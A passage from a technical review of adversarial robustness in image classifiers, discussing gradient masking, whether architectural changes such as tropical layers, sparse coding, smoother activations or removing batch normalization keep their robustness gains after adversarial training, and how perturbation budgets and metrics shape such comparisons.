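The first row is a clear case of an architectural gain that was never real. The second row fits the wider argument less well, because adversarial training did not remove the masking. The masking came from jumps in the activation function, which remain when the weights change. Only a better attack exposed the false robustness.

The masking also spoiled the training, because the training attack could not reliably find adversarial examples and so the network did not learn to resist them. The adversarially trained ReLU ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept 43.7% accuracy under PGD at the same budget. The two networks come from different groups, but a gap of over 40 points is too large for that to explain.

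A false gain disappears only if adversarial training can remove the masking that produced it. The obvious candidate is masking that comes from the learned weights, which Athalye and colleagues distinguish from masking that the design makes unavoidable. Even then, the training attack has to be strong enough, because single-step adversarial training can create masking of its own, as it does in catastrophic overfitting.

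### Flat boundaries and label-only attacks

An attack can also find an adversarial example that is needlessly far from the image, which makes the network look more robust than it is. This is more likely when the boundary is strongly curved. Rahmati and colleagues, in *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword*, studied the effect on ImageNet with two ResNet-50s, one with standard and one with adversarial training. They define the robustness gain as

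η = (ℓ2 size of the perturbation that fools the adversarially trained network) / (ℓ2 size of the perturbation that fools the ordinary network)

DeepFool, which has full access to the network, needed perturbations of 3.618 and 0.209, a gain of about 17. Rahmati and colleagues also ran three attacks that use only the predicted label (the boundary attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA). They plot these gains without stating figures, but the gains were generally lower than DeepFool's and rose with the number of queries, that is, images the attacker submitted to the network to get a label.

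Suppose a label-only attack with few queries finds perturbations ten times as large as DeepFool's on the ordinary network, but only twice as large on the adversarially trained one, because its boundary is flatter and easier to follow. The perturbation sizes would be 2.09 and 7.24, so the measured gain from adversarial training would be about 3.5 times instead of 17, even though neither boundary had moved. The results for GeoDA, which assumes that the boundary is nearly flat, fit this explanation. GeoDA did about as well as HopSkipJump on the ordinary network, but found much smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained one with the same number of queries.

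Flatness also helped DeepFool. It took a median of four iterations on the ordinary network and two on the adversarially trained one, with maximums of fifteen and four. An attack with a small, fixed number of steps is therefore more likely to finish its search on an adversarially trained network.

The same effect could make a redesigned network look more robust than it is until adversarial training flattens its decision boundary. It matters less for attacks that run until they stop improving, so it is good to use many steps and check that adding more doesn't change the result.

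### Claims of robustness without adversarial training

Several groups have reported architectures that resist attacks after standard training alone. Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, changed only the first layer, aiming to filter out adversarial noise before it spreads. In a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, they enlarged the layer's filters from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels and increased their number from 16 to 256. They then added max-pooling, which outputs the largest value in each 5 × 5 window. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 91.26% to 83.09%.

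They tested the network with FGSM, 40-step PGD and AutoAttack, mostly with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. None of the attacks was designed for the new layer. The supplement to their 2024 preprint gives accuracy under AutoAttack at several budgets.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary first layer | Modified first layer |
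|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 11.40% | 55.23% |
| 2/255 | 0.06% | 27.12% |
| 4/255 | 0.00% | 2.97% |
| 8/255 | – | 0.00% |

In five of the seven networks with the modified layer, PGD did slightly less damage than FGSM, which suggests masking because an attack with more steps should do at least as much. However, the difference was never more than 1.3 points, and in the ResNet-20 it reversed at larger budgets. At 2/255, accuracy was 40.18% under FGSM and 36.79% under PGD. Within a budget as small as 1/255, the loss may be so close to linear that one step works about as well as forty.

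The AutoAttack results are evidence against this view. The modified layer's lead over the ordinary one was 33.0 points under PGD and 42.7 under AutoAttack. If the lead came from masking, the stronger attack should have reduced it. The gain at small budgets is therefore probably at least partly real, though an adaptive attack could still lower it. Suresh and colleagues also cite plots of a smoother loss surface, but these appear to show how the loss varies with the network's weights, whereas masking depends on how it varies with the input.

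They also report an adversarial training experiment on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with the modified layer kept 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, apparently at 1/255, and one with the ordinary layer kept 1.05%. The comparison is unreliable because the 2025 paper labels the ordinary network as adversarially trained and the 2024 preprint does not. If it was, the training probably failed, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Peng and colleagues tested kept 34.96% at the larger perturbation of 4/255.

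Architecture search, in which an algorithm chooses how a network's layers connect, is another possible source of robust designs. In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues compared searched networks with hand-designed ones after standard training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best searched network, NSGA-Net, kept 66.08% accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, compared with 53.53% for the best hand-designed one, DenseNet-169. Under ten-step PGD, DenseNet-169 did better, keeping 26.21% compared with NSGA-Net's 11.1%. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, gave nearly the same result as PGD even with ten restarts.

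The hand-designed networks' lead under PGD may be unreliable too. Devaguptapu and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 kept 24.27% accuracy under PGD, but the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked with twenty steps at the same budget kept 0.0%. Something in the training or the attack must differ, and an attack that works poorly on every network is a bad basis for ranking them. Devaguptapu and colleagues relied mainly on standard white-box attacks and did not adapt them to particular architectures.

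Brain-inspired networks have had a more demanding test. Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, examined four published models:

- Retina samples the image more finely at a point of focus than around it, as the eye does.
- CNNF has feedback connections that let later layers correct earlier ones.
- VOneNet begins with a fixed bank of filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain, and adds random noise.
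- MiceV1 learns to match recordings from the visual cortex of mice. This changes the training objective and not the architecture.

Machiraju and colleagues attacked all four models with AutoPGD at budgets from 0.25/255 to 8/255, using the methods of Athalye and colleagues to overcome gradient masking. Robust accuracy was at least three percentage points lower than the original papers reported, with CNNF particularly affected, so some of the claimed robustness was false. At small budgets, the models still did about as well as adversarially trained versions of their base networks, or better, but they did worse at 4/255 and 8/255.

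These tests used gradients throughout, so they complement the gradient-free part of AutoAttack that Suresh and colleagues ran. Neither study is conclusive, but a clear advantage over ordinary networks remained at small budgets in both.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking. Each is a result that could not occur if the gradient-based attack were working properly.

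| If the attack works | Sign of masking |
|---|---|
| Many steps do at least as much damage as one | A single-step attack does more damage |
| Using gradients helps the attacker | An attack without access to gradients succeeds more often |
| With no limit on perturbation size, every attack succeeds | Some images survive an unlimited attack |
| Random search finds nothing that the attack missed | 100,000 or more random points within the budget include adversarial examples that the attack missed |
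| A much larger budget brings many more successes | The success rate hardly rises |

The evidence on the tropical network is mixed. After standard training, SPSA succeeded less often against it than ℓ∞ PGD did, so the second sign is absent. The tropical layer's advantage over the ordinary layer was also larger under SPSA (33.6 percentage points) than under PGD (21.3). But the third sign is present, because many images survived the unlimited Carlini–Wagner attack. PGD may also overestimate the layer's robustness, since SPSA could fail in the same flat regions of the loss. An attack designed around the tropical distance is a stronger test than any of these.

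Passing all five checks does not rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may miss some cases, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents one. Attacks can disprove a claim of robustness but cannot prove it, because a better attack may exist.

Still, simple checks catch many cases of masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) concludes that two existing tests would have given strong evidence of masking in that defence. One was to plot the loss around an image. The plot showed a spiky surface full of local minima, which became much smoother when the network's random preprocessing was held fixed.

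A network can have both masked gradients and some real robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes several ways to measure it. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests comparing accuracy under white-box and black-box attacks. When white-box accuracy is high, low black-box accuracy strongly suggests masking, while fair black-box accuracy means the network probably has some masking and some real robustness.

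A comparison of four networks therefore needs attacks adapted to the redesigned architecture in training as well as in testing, because the training attack can fail, as it did with k-WTA. If stronger attacks steadily shrink the redesign's lead after standard training, at a perturbation budget where the ordinary network still classifies some images correctly, the lead came at least partly from masking. If the lead holds up against adapted and gradient-free attacks but is absent after adversarial training, masking is a poor explanation for the loss.

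## Which architectural changes straightening makes redundant

If a redesigned network is more robust than the original under standard training, even against strong attacks, whether adversarial training cancels that advantage may depend on its cause. Reducing either the curvature or the slope of the loss means an attacker needs a larger perturbation. Adversarial training already straightens the loss near the data, so an architectural change that only straightens it further should add little, while one that reduces the slope could still help.

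### Halving the curvature or the slope

The lower bound on the minimal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived makes this comparison concrete. With g for the slope of the loss at the image, ν for its largest curvature and c for the rise in loss that changes the prediction, the bound is

(g/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

Suppose g = 1 and c = 1 under both kinds of training, and ν is 10 after standard training and 0.5 after adversarial training. The table shows the bound for the original architecture and three hypothetical redesigns, with the gain from each redesign in brackets.

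| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original architecture | 0.358 | 0.828 |
| Curvature ν halved | 0.463 (29%) | 0.899 (9%) |
| Slope g halved | 0.400 (12%) | 1.236 (49%) |
| Required rise c doubled | 0.540 (51%) | 1.464 (77%) |

The same formula predicts that, as the loss straightens, the gain from a redesign that lowers curvature shrinks and the gain from one that lowers slope grows. Whether curvature or slope matters more depends on the ratio νc/g². When the ratio is large, most of the rise in loss comes from curvature, and the bound is close to √(2c/ν), which doesn't contain g. As the ratio falls, the loss approaches a straight line and the bound approaches c/g, which doesn't contain ν.

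These numbers are illustrative and give only a lower bound on the minimal perturbation. They also assume that adversarial training changes only ν, but real training changes g and c too. If adversarial training also cut the slope g to 0.3, the bound would be 1.488, and halving the curvature would raise it to 1.872. That 26% gain is close to the 29% gain under standard training. The gain from lower curvature shrinks a lot only if adversarial training reduces ν much more than it reduces g², so we can't tell from curvature measurements alone how much a straightening architecture would still add.

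The bound also does not predict that the gain disappears. In absolute terms, halving the curvature adds 0.105 under standard training and 0.071 under adversarial training, but the tropical layer lost nearly all of its lead on CIFAR-10. Curvature can explain so large a loss only if adversarial training brings both architectures to about the same ν, so that the redesign no longer lowers curvature.

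A redesign that lowers the slope, g, may not increase robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can cause gradient masking, which in the bound corresponds to a change that reduces c along with g. If both halve, the distance along a straight ramp, c/g, does not change.

### Sparse coding networks

Some designs resist attacks while adding curvature, at least inside the network. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, built image classifiers whose first layer consists of competing neurons. In an ordinary layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels and applies an activation function to that sum alone. In a sparse coding layer, each active neuron also inhibits the others, in proportion to its own response and to the overlap between their weights. The responses settle at values that minimize

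½ ‖s − Φa‖² + λ (sum of the responses)

where s is the image, a is the list of responses, none of them negative, and the columns of Φ are the neurons' weight vectors. The first term measures how badly the active neurons reconstruct the image, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps most of them inactive.

If neurons A and B have weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their overlap is 0.6. With a threshold of λ = 0.1, A responds to the input (1, 0) at 0.9 and B stays inactive. Moving the input to (1, 0.5) doesn't change A's weighted sum, so an ordinary neuron with the same weights and threshold would still respond at 0.9. But B is now active and inhibits A, and both settle at 0.5625. With the second coordinate held at 0.5, the first has to rise to about 1.34 to bring A back to 0.9. The set of inputs that produce the same response from A therefore bends away from the origin, whereas for an ordinary neuron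 it is flat.

Paiton and colleagues measured this bending for 100 neurons, using 600 two-dimensional slices through the input space per neuron. They found it in nearly all of the slices relevant to the data, and found more of it in layers with more neurons per pixel. They argue that the bending restricts an attacker, because a neuron's response rises fastest at right angles to its equal-response surface. For an ordinary neuron, that means adding a multiple of the neuron's weights, whatever the image contains. For a competing neuron, the attacker also has to remove features that rival neurons respond to, so the image looks more like the feature the neuron detects.

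The two-neuron example reproduces this. At (1, 0.5), the gradient of A's response is (1, −0.75), compared with (1, 0) for the ordinary neuron. The example also shows why sparse coding is hard to classify by the bound, because competition changes the response's slope and starting value as well as its curvature. The competing neuron's gradient has length 1.25 instead of 1, which should help the attacker, but its response starts at 0.5625 instead of 0.9, so an attacker must raise it by more to reach a given level.

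Paiton and colleagues compared the robustness of networks with and without a sparse coding layer on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They matched the networks' number of trainable weights, accuracy and how well their confidence reflected their accuracy. The attack picked a wrong class at random and changed the image by as much as needed for the network to assign that class 90% confidence. In all but one comparison, the attack needed a larger change on average to fool the network with the sparse coding layer. The layer's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and in networks with more layers above it.

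Some of this advantage may come from training. The sparse coding layer learned to reconstruct images without labels, whereas every layer of the ordinary networks learned to classify, so the first layers differ in how they learn as well as in how they compute. A perturbation that produces 90% confidence is also larger than one that only reaches the decision boundary. The attack relied on gradients throughout, so the larger perturbations could partly reflect its failure to find smaller ones.

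Paiton and colleagues did not train the networks adversarially or measure the location or curvature of the decision boundary, so their experiment does not show how the layer interacts with adversarial training. They predict that combining the layer with a defence that changes the training would improve robustness further rather than cancel the layer's benefit.

The sparse coding layer's curvature may survive adversarial training. Training can straighten the tropical layer's boundary just by moving the class points, but it would have to make all of a sparse coding layer's weight vectors perpendicular to flatten its equal-response surfaces completely. That is impossible when there are more neurons than pixels, as in one of the networks that Paiton and colleagues trained on natural images, which had 768 neurons for 256 pixels. Some competition therefore has to remain in the layer, though the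 layers above it could still learn a boundary that this competition barely affects.

### Low-curvature activation functions

An activation function that bends gently is a purer case of a change in curvature. Consider a score that depends on one hidden neuron, v·a(w·x), where a is the activation function, w is the vector of input weights and v is the positive output weight. The slope, meaning the length of the gradient, is v a′ ‖w‖, and the largest curvature is v a″ ‖w‖². Halving the second derivative a″ therefore halves the curvature, and the slope stays about the same if a′ does. In the table above, this redesign's gain falls from 29% to 9%.

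Common activation functions differ in how sharply they bend. The second derivative reaches a maximum of 0.25 for the softplus, log(1 + e^z), 0.50 for the SiLU, and about 0.80 for the GELU. The ReLU has a corner, where its curvature has no finite bound.

A limit on a″ does not by itself limit the network's curvature, because the weights can compensate. A softplus with sharpness β, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, has a maximum second derivative of β/4, so halving β halves that maximum. But if training then doubles w and halves v, the network computes the same function, with the same curvature. A low-curvature activation makes a low-curvature network only if something also restrains the weights, such as a penalty on their size, or if training happens not to increase them.

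Adversarial training restrains the network in this way, since it penalizes steep and curved losses whatever their cause. It may bring networks with sharp and gentle activations to the same curvature, which makes the gentler activation redundant. Or it may find a low-curvature solution more easily when the activation bends gently, in which case some of the robustness gain remains.

The ImageNet results of Peng and colleagues favour the second outcome. After adversarial training, their ResNet-50 was least robust with the ReLU, more robust with the GELU and most robust with the SiLU, so robustness rose as the activation function's maximum second derivative fell. But this comparison covers only three activation functions, and the smooth ones may help for another reason, by giving the training attack better gradients.

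The bound predicts a smaller but nonzero gain after adversarial training, so a gain of about three points is compatible with it. Peng and colleagues do not give results for the same three networks after standard training, so we cannot tell from their results whether the gain shrank.

### Batch normalization under standard training

Removing batch normalization is a candidate for the other kind of change, one that works mainly through slope. For each channel, a batch normalization layer replaces a value h with

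γ (h − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. If a channel varies little, with σ = 0.1, the division makes the output ten times as steep, unless a small γ compensates. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, point to a theoretical analysis in which stacking many such layers makes a network's gradients grow exponentially with depth.

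Networks with and without batch normalization were trained in the standard way and attacked with 20 steps of ℓ∞ PGD. Going by the listed pixel ranges, the attack budget was roughly 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. VGG8 is a plain eight-layer network.

| | With batch normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 35.7% | 52.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| VGG8, SVHN | 10% | 27.1% |

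The WideResNet in the right-hand column still had one batch normalization layer, just before its classification layer, which may partly explain its smaller gain. Removing batch normalization lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. In four pairs of ready-made VGG networks on ImageNet, those with batch normalization also had 8.5 to 11 points lower top-five accuracy under PGD.

Galloway and colleagues say they did not intend a formal security evaluation, but gradient masking seems an unlikely explanation. Doubling the number of PGD steps on a 16-layer network lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points. On ImageNet, adversarial examples made for one network and tried on another gave results consistent with the direct attacks.

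In another experiment, Galloway and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to 56 × 56 pixels and trained a small network on them, with and without batch normalization in one hidden layer. Under attack, the network kept 8.6% accuracy with batch normalization and 53.2% without it. Adding a penalty on large weights, which holds down the slope, raised these figures to 66.2% and 87.9% and so cut the gap from 44.6 points to 21.7. We would expect this if batch normalization does much of its harm by making the network steeper, but they did not measure g or ν, and limiting the weights also restrains curvature.

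Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, offer a different explanation. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images, but at test time the network uses averages stored during training. After standard training, these averages describe only unaltered images, so they no longer fit when an attack shifts the values inside the network. When they recomputed μ and σ from each batch of attacked CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-20's accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

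That test may make the explanation look stronger than it is. If the attack prepared its perturbations against the network with stored averages, recomputing the averages changed the network after the attack had finished. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) ran a similar test under harder conditions in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*. They took a ResNet-20 with standard training, updated only its stored averages by running adversarial images through it, and then attacked the updated network with AutoAttack at 8/255. Its robust accuracy stayed below 1%, and smaller budgets did not change the conclusion. Training the scales and shifts on adversarial images as well raised robust accuracy to 29.5%, compared with 41.6% for adversarial training of the whole network. Wrong averages alone therefore don't seem to explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable.

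### Mixed statistics in adversarial training

Batch normalization causes a further problem in some forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues train only on adversarial images, but many other researchers mix unaltered and adversarial images in each batch to preserve clean accuracy. A batch normalization layer then computes one mean and one standard deviation for both kinds of image.

Suppose that a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on the unaltered images, and mean 2 and variance 4 on the adversarial ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 1 and variance 3.5, of which 2.5 is the average variance within the two groups and 1 comes from the distance between their means. After normalization, a typical unaltered image is at −0.53 and a typical adversarial image is at +0.53. If each group were normalized with its own statistics, both would be at 0. With shared statistics, the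 later layers have to handle two sets of values with different centers, and the averages stored for test time match neither set.

Xie and Yuille (2019) tested this account in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, using ImageNet, a 152-layer ResNet and a large ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Their attack ran PGD for 2,000 steps towards a random wrong class. This kind of attack is easier to resist than one that accepts any wrong class. Group normalization, in the last row, computes its statistics from each image separately.

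| Training images | Normalization | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered and adversarial | Batch | 20.9% |
| Adversarial only | Batch | 39.2% |
| Unaltered and adversarial | Separate batch layers for each kind | 38.3% |
| Unaltered and adversarial | Group | 39.0% |

Three different ways of keeping the statistics separate give almost the same robust accuracy, which is strong evidence for the account at this budget. The network with mixed statistics kept losing accuracy as the attack took more steps, while the others levelled off, so a short attack would have hidden much of the difference.

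The comparison between the second and last rows matters most for the question of cancellation. Replacing batch normalization adds 18.1 points when the training batches mix clean and adversarial images, but a network that keeps batch normalization and trains only on adversarial images does just as well. The gain from the architectural change therefore depends on mixing the two kinds of image, and neither slope nor curvature is needed to explain it.

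Batch normalization still slightly reduces robustness when every training image is adversarial. Xie and Yuille found that some channels' variances in individual batches still did not match the stored averages at the end of training. Normalizing with the stored averages for the last ten epochs, as the network does in testing, raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%.

### Removing batch normalization

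Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, went further and removed such layers entirely. They kept training stable by using a version of ResNet that rescales each layer's weights instead of its outputs. They trained on ImageNet with equal weight on unaltered and adversarial images, at a budget of 8/255. In their abstract, a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD rises from 13.57% to 23.56%, but their detailed results give 22.45% for the second figure. The table uses the detailed results.

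| | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| ResNet-50, none | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |
| ResNet-26, batch normalization | 52.65% | 10.55% | 3.78% |
| ResNet-26, none | 70.13% | 12.24% | 5.04% |

The change helps under standard training and also after adversarial training, which seems to fit the prediction about slope well. But for the ResNet-50, the gain falls from 8.88 points under PGD to 3.13 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Wang and colleagues ran a fast version of AutoAttack with two gradient-based attacks.

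Much of the remaining gain in robust accuracy comes from higher clean accuracy. AutoAttack succeeded on about 92.8% of the images that the ResNet-26 had classified correctly, with or without batch normalization. The version without it has higher robust accuracy only because it classified more clean images correctly. In the ResNet-50, removing batch normalization lowered the attack's success rate only from 89.5% to 87.4%. The change was valuable mainly because these networks lost less clean accuracy during adversarial training, not because it moved the decision boundary away from the images.

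Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to mixed statistics, but two findings suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Xie and Yuille report that at 8/255, the budget used here, networks with ordinary batch normalization can withstand strong attacks even with mixed batches, presumably because smaller perturbations shift the statistics less. When Wang and colleagues gave a ResNet-26 instance normalization, which computes statistics separately for each image, accuracy under PGD rose only from 10.55% to 11.06%. If mixing were the entire problem, instance normalization should have produced most of the improvement to 12.24%.

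They also measured the ResNet-26s on 500 ImageNet images. Removing batch normalization raised the average gap in probability between the correct class and its closest rival from 0.32 to 0.47. It also raised boundary thickness, the distance over which that kind of gap closes along an attack, from 17.5 to 31.5. A larger initial gap suggests a larger c, and a gap that closes over a longer distance suggests a gentler average slope. The bound predicts a lasting gain from either change. But the measurements do not isolate curvature, and they cover only the adversarially trained networks.

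The results with standard training can't complete the comparison, because the ordinary ResNet-50 had only 0.04% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Galloway and colleagues did find an effect at the budgets they used, but they tested other networks and chose not to use adversarial training. It would therefore be meaningless to treat the difference between their 17-point gain on CIFAR-10 and the 9-point gain on ImageNet as an interaction between architecture and training.

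Xie and Yuille's results also show that the next network to train is one without batch normalization, using only adversarial images so that mixed statistics play no part. If it were clearly more robust than its counterpart with batch normalization at a budget of around 2/255, where networks with standard training also keep some accuracy, that would be real evidence for the slope explanation.

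## How cancellation appears in attack success rates and perturbation sizes

A study's perturbation budget can determine whether it finds cancellation. Even with perfect attacks on the same four networks, adversarial training can seem to remove the robustness gained from an architectural change at one budget and to be necessary for that gain at another.

### Four networks, two verdicts

Suppose we know the ℓ2 size of every image's minimal perturbation, and that in each network these sizes are spread evenly from zero to twice their mean. An attack with budget ε then succeeds on a share ε/(2 × mean) of the images, up to 100%. Suppose also that the mean is 0.10 for the original architecture and 0.15 for the changed one under standard training, and 1.0 and 1.1 under adversarial training. The original architecture's tenfold increase is plausible, since *Adversarial training may be a double-edged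 sword* reports a seventeenfold increase for a ResNet-50.

| | Original | Changed | Gain from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean perturbation, standard training | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 (50%) |
| Mean perturbation, adversarial training | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 (10%) |
| Attack success at ε = 0.1, standard training | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points |
| Attack success at ε = 0.1, adversarial training | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
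| Attack success at ε = 0.5, standard training | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Attack success at ε = 0.5, adversarial training | 25% | 22.7% | 2.3 points |

Someone who tested only at a perturbation size of 0.1 would conclude that adversarial training cancels nearly all of the robustness gained from the new architecture, while testing only at 0.5 would suggest that the architecture helps only after adversarial training.

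Both conclusions arise because an attack success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. At a budget of 0.1, attacks on the adversarially trained networks rarely succeed, so the architecture change has few successful attacks left to prevent (a floor effect). At 0.5, the budget is larger than every minimal perturbation in the two networks with standard training, so attacks always succeed on both, even though one network's boundary is farther away than the other's.

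In this example, the interaction in success rates is negative for budgets below about 0.296 and positive from there up to 2.2. At 2.2, attacks succeed on every image in all four networks.

### What each scale measures

The mean perturbations in the table also give two answers, depending on whether we subtract or divide. Let m be the mean minimal perturbation, with O and C for the original and changed architectures and S and A for standard and adversarial training. The additive interaction is

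(m_CA − m_OA) − (m_CS − m_OS) = 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05

and the proportional interaction is

(m_CA / m_OA) ÷ (m_CS / m_OS) = 1.1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.73

where a value of 1 would mean no interaction. The change adds twice as much distance after adversarial training, but multiplies the distance by a smaller factor.

The right scale depends on the question. For a defender who knows the attacker's budget, percentage points at that budget are the most useful measure because they show how many more images survive. The additive scale measures how much farther the attacker has to push an image. The proportional scale is better for testing whether a mechanism still works. If the loss is linear, the distance to the boundary is c/g, so halving the slope g always doubles the distance. The additive scale would show that same doubling as a gain of 0.1 if the distance started at 0.1, and as a gain of 1.0 if it started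 at 1.0.

With the other three means held fixed, the additive interaction is zero if the last mean is 1.05, and the proportional interaction is zero if it is 1.5. Any value in between, including the 1.1 in the example, counts as reinforcement on the additive scale and partial cancellation on the proportional scale. Complete cancellation means that the last mean is 1.0 on either scale, so "the gain disappears" is a much clearer claim than "the gain shrinks".

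On CIFAR-10, the tropical layer loses almost all of its robustness gain under adversarial training, whichever scale is used to measure it. The four success rates of ℓ∞ PGD at 4/255 all lie between 48% and 82%. If the minimal perturbations were evenly distributed, as in the example, their means under standard training would be about 2.5 brightness steps without the layer and 3.3 with it. Under adversarial training, the mean would be about 4.1 for both networks, so the gain would fall from 36% to under 1%. Floor and ceiling effects are therefore a poor explanation for this result, but the rates come from a single budget, and the two adversarially trained networks may differ at others.

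### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD shows only whether it succeeded on each image. The size of its perturbation is uninformative, because PGD is designed to increase the loss as much as possible within the budget and usually uses all of it. A smallest-perturbation attack such as DeepFool estimates each image's distance to the decision boundary.

Researchers can turn either kind of result into a curve of attack success against budget. For smallest-perturbation attacks, Dong and colleagues count the perturbations smaller than each ε. For fixed-budget attacks, they search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image. For example, if PGD fails at 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, they would try 6/255 next.

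For images that the network classifies correctly, the mean minimal perturbation equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. The additive gain from an architectural change is therefore the area between two such curves, which counts differences even at budgets that no realistic attacker would use. In the example, less than 6% of the 0.10 gain after adversarial training comes from budgets below 0.5, whereas all of the 0.05 gain after standard training comes from budgets below 0.3.

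Scionis and colleagues propose a ranking based on these areas, the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieves, then compute the area under the curve for a hypothetical network that achieves all of these distances. A network's index is its own area divided by the hypothetical network's area. The index doesn't require choosing a budget, but differences in it are still additive because every network has the same denominator. In the example, the index would increase twice as much for the 10% gain as for the 50% gain.

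Another solution is to let the budget vary between networks. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) chose ε for each model so that the best attack left roughly 50% accuracy, which keeps every measurement away from the lowest and highest possible values. *RoBIC* (2021) criticizes benchmarks for setting budgets arbitrarily and instead reports the "half-distortion", the perturbation size at which attacks succeed on half of the images. In the example, the half-distortions equal the means, so we would still have to choose whether to subtract or divide them.

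Errors in the attack carry over to all of these measures. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the 2019 evaluation found a median ℓ2 perturbation of 1.15 with its own attack and 3.24 with the Carlini–Wagner attack. If an attack overestimated the perturbation by the same factor on just one of the four networks, the error would be much larger than a 50% gain.

### Averages over successful attacks

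Averages over only the successful perturbations, like the Carlini–Wagner averages for the tropical network, can make cancellation appear where there is none. At a budget of 0.1 in the example, the successful perturbations in each network are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so the average is 0.05 in all four networks and the architecture seems to make no difference.

At a budget of 0.5, the attack succeeds on every image for both networks with standard training, so their average successful perturbations equal the true means, 0.10 and 0.15. In both adversarially trained networks, the successful perturbations range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. The published figures would suggest that adversarial training eliminated the architecture's gain of 0.05, when the gain had actually doubled to 0.10.

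*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends reporting perturbation sizes instead of success rates for attacks without a size limit. If such an attack fails on some images, a median is safer than an average, because the failures can count as larger than every perturbation found. The median is then usable as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. The Carlini–Wagner attack on the tropical network on MNIST succeeded on too few images for this, since the test error under attack was only 6.0% after standard training.

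One can also compare perturbation sizes using only the images where the attack succeeded in every condition. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) does this when comparing how visible different perturbations are, because the attack otherwise succeeds on a different set of images in each condition. This makes the comparison fair, but the remaining images are the easiest to attack, so the result may not hold for the others.

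### Published curves

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing results at a single budget with curves covering a range of budgets. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three recent machine learning conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one budget.

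They also compared five CIFAR-10 networks with the same small architecture but different training. The table shows the share of test images that three of them got wrong under ℓ∞ PGD. The robust-loss method trains a network to minimize an upper bound on its worst-case loss.

| Budget | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% |
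| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% |

Adversarial training leads standard training by 22 points at a perturbation budget of 1/255, 31 at 4/255 and 8 at 8/255. It also does better than the robust loss at 1/255, but 19 points worse at 8/255. The left-hand column is a problem for comparing architectures, because at 4/255 or 8/255 a redesign could make the standard-trained network somewhat more robust and easily still leave its error at 99% or 100%.

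Risse and colleagues also prove that testing at a few more budgets may not settle which of two classifiers is more robust. For any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Their proof uses artificial data, but real networks show milder versions of this effect. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) compares a network trained with a new penalty to one trained against 40-step PGD. Both have clean accuracy above 99.4% and are about equally robust at small budgets. The PGD-trained network moves ahead when the perturbation reaches between 1.2% and 1.4% of the image's length, and it leads by 15.7 points at 15%.

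Curves cross more often under some norms than others. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust models and found only one pair whose ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the usual budget. Many models still changed rank as the budget changed. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places.

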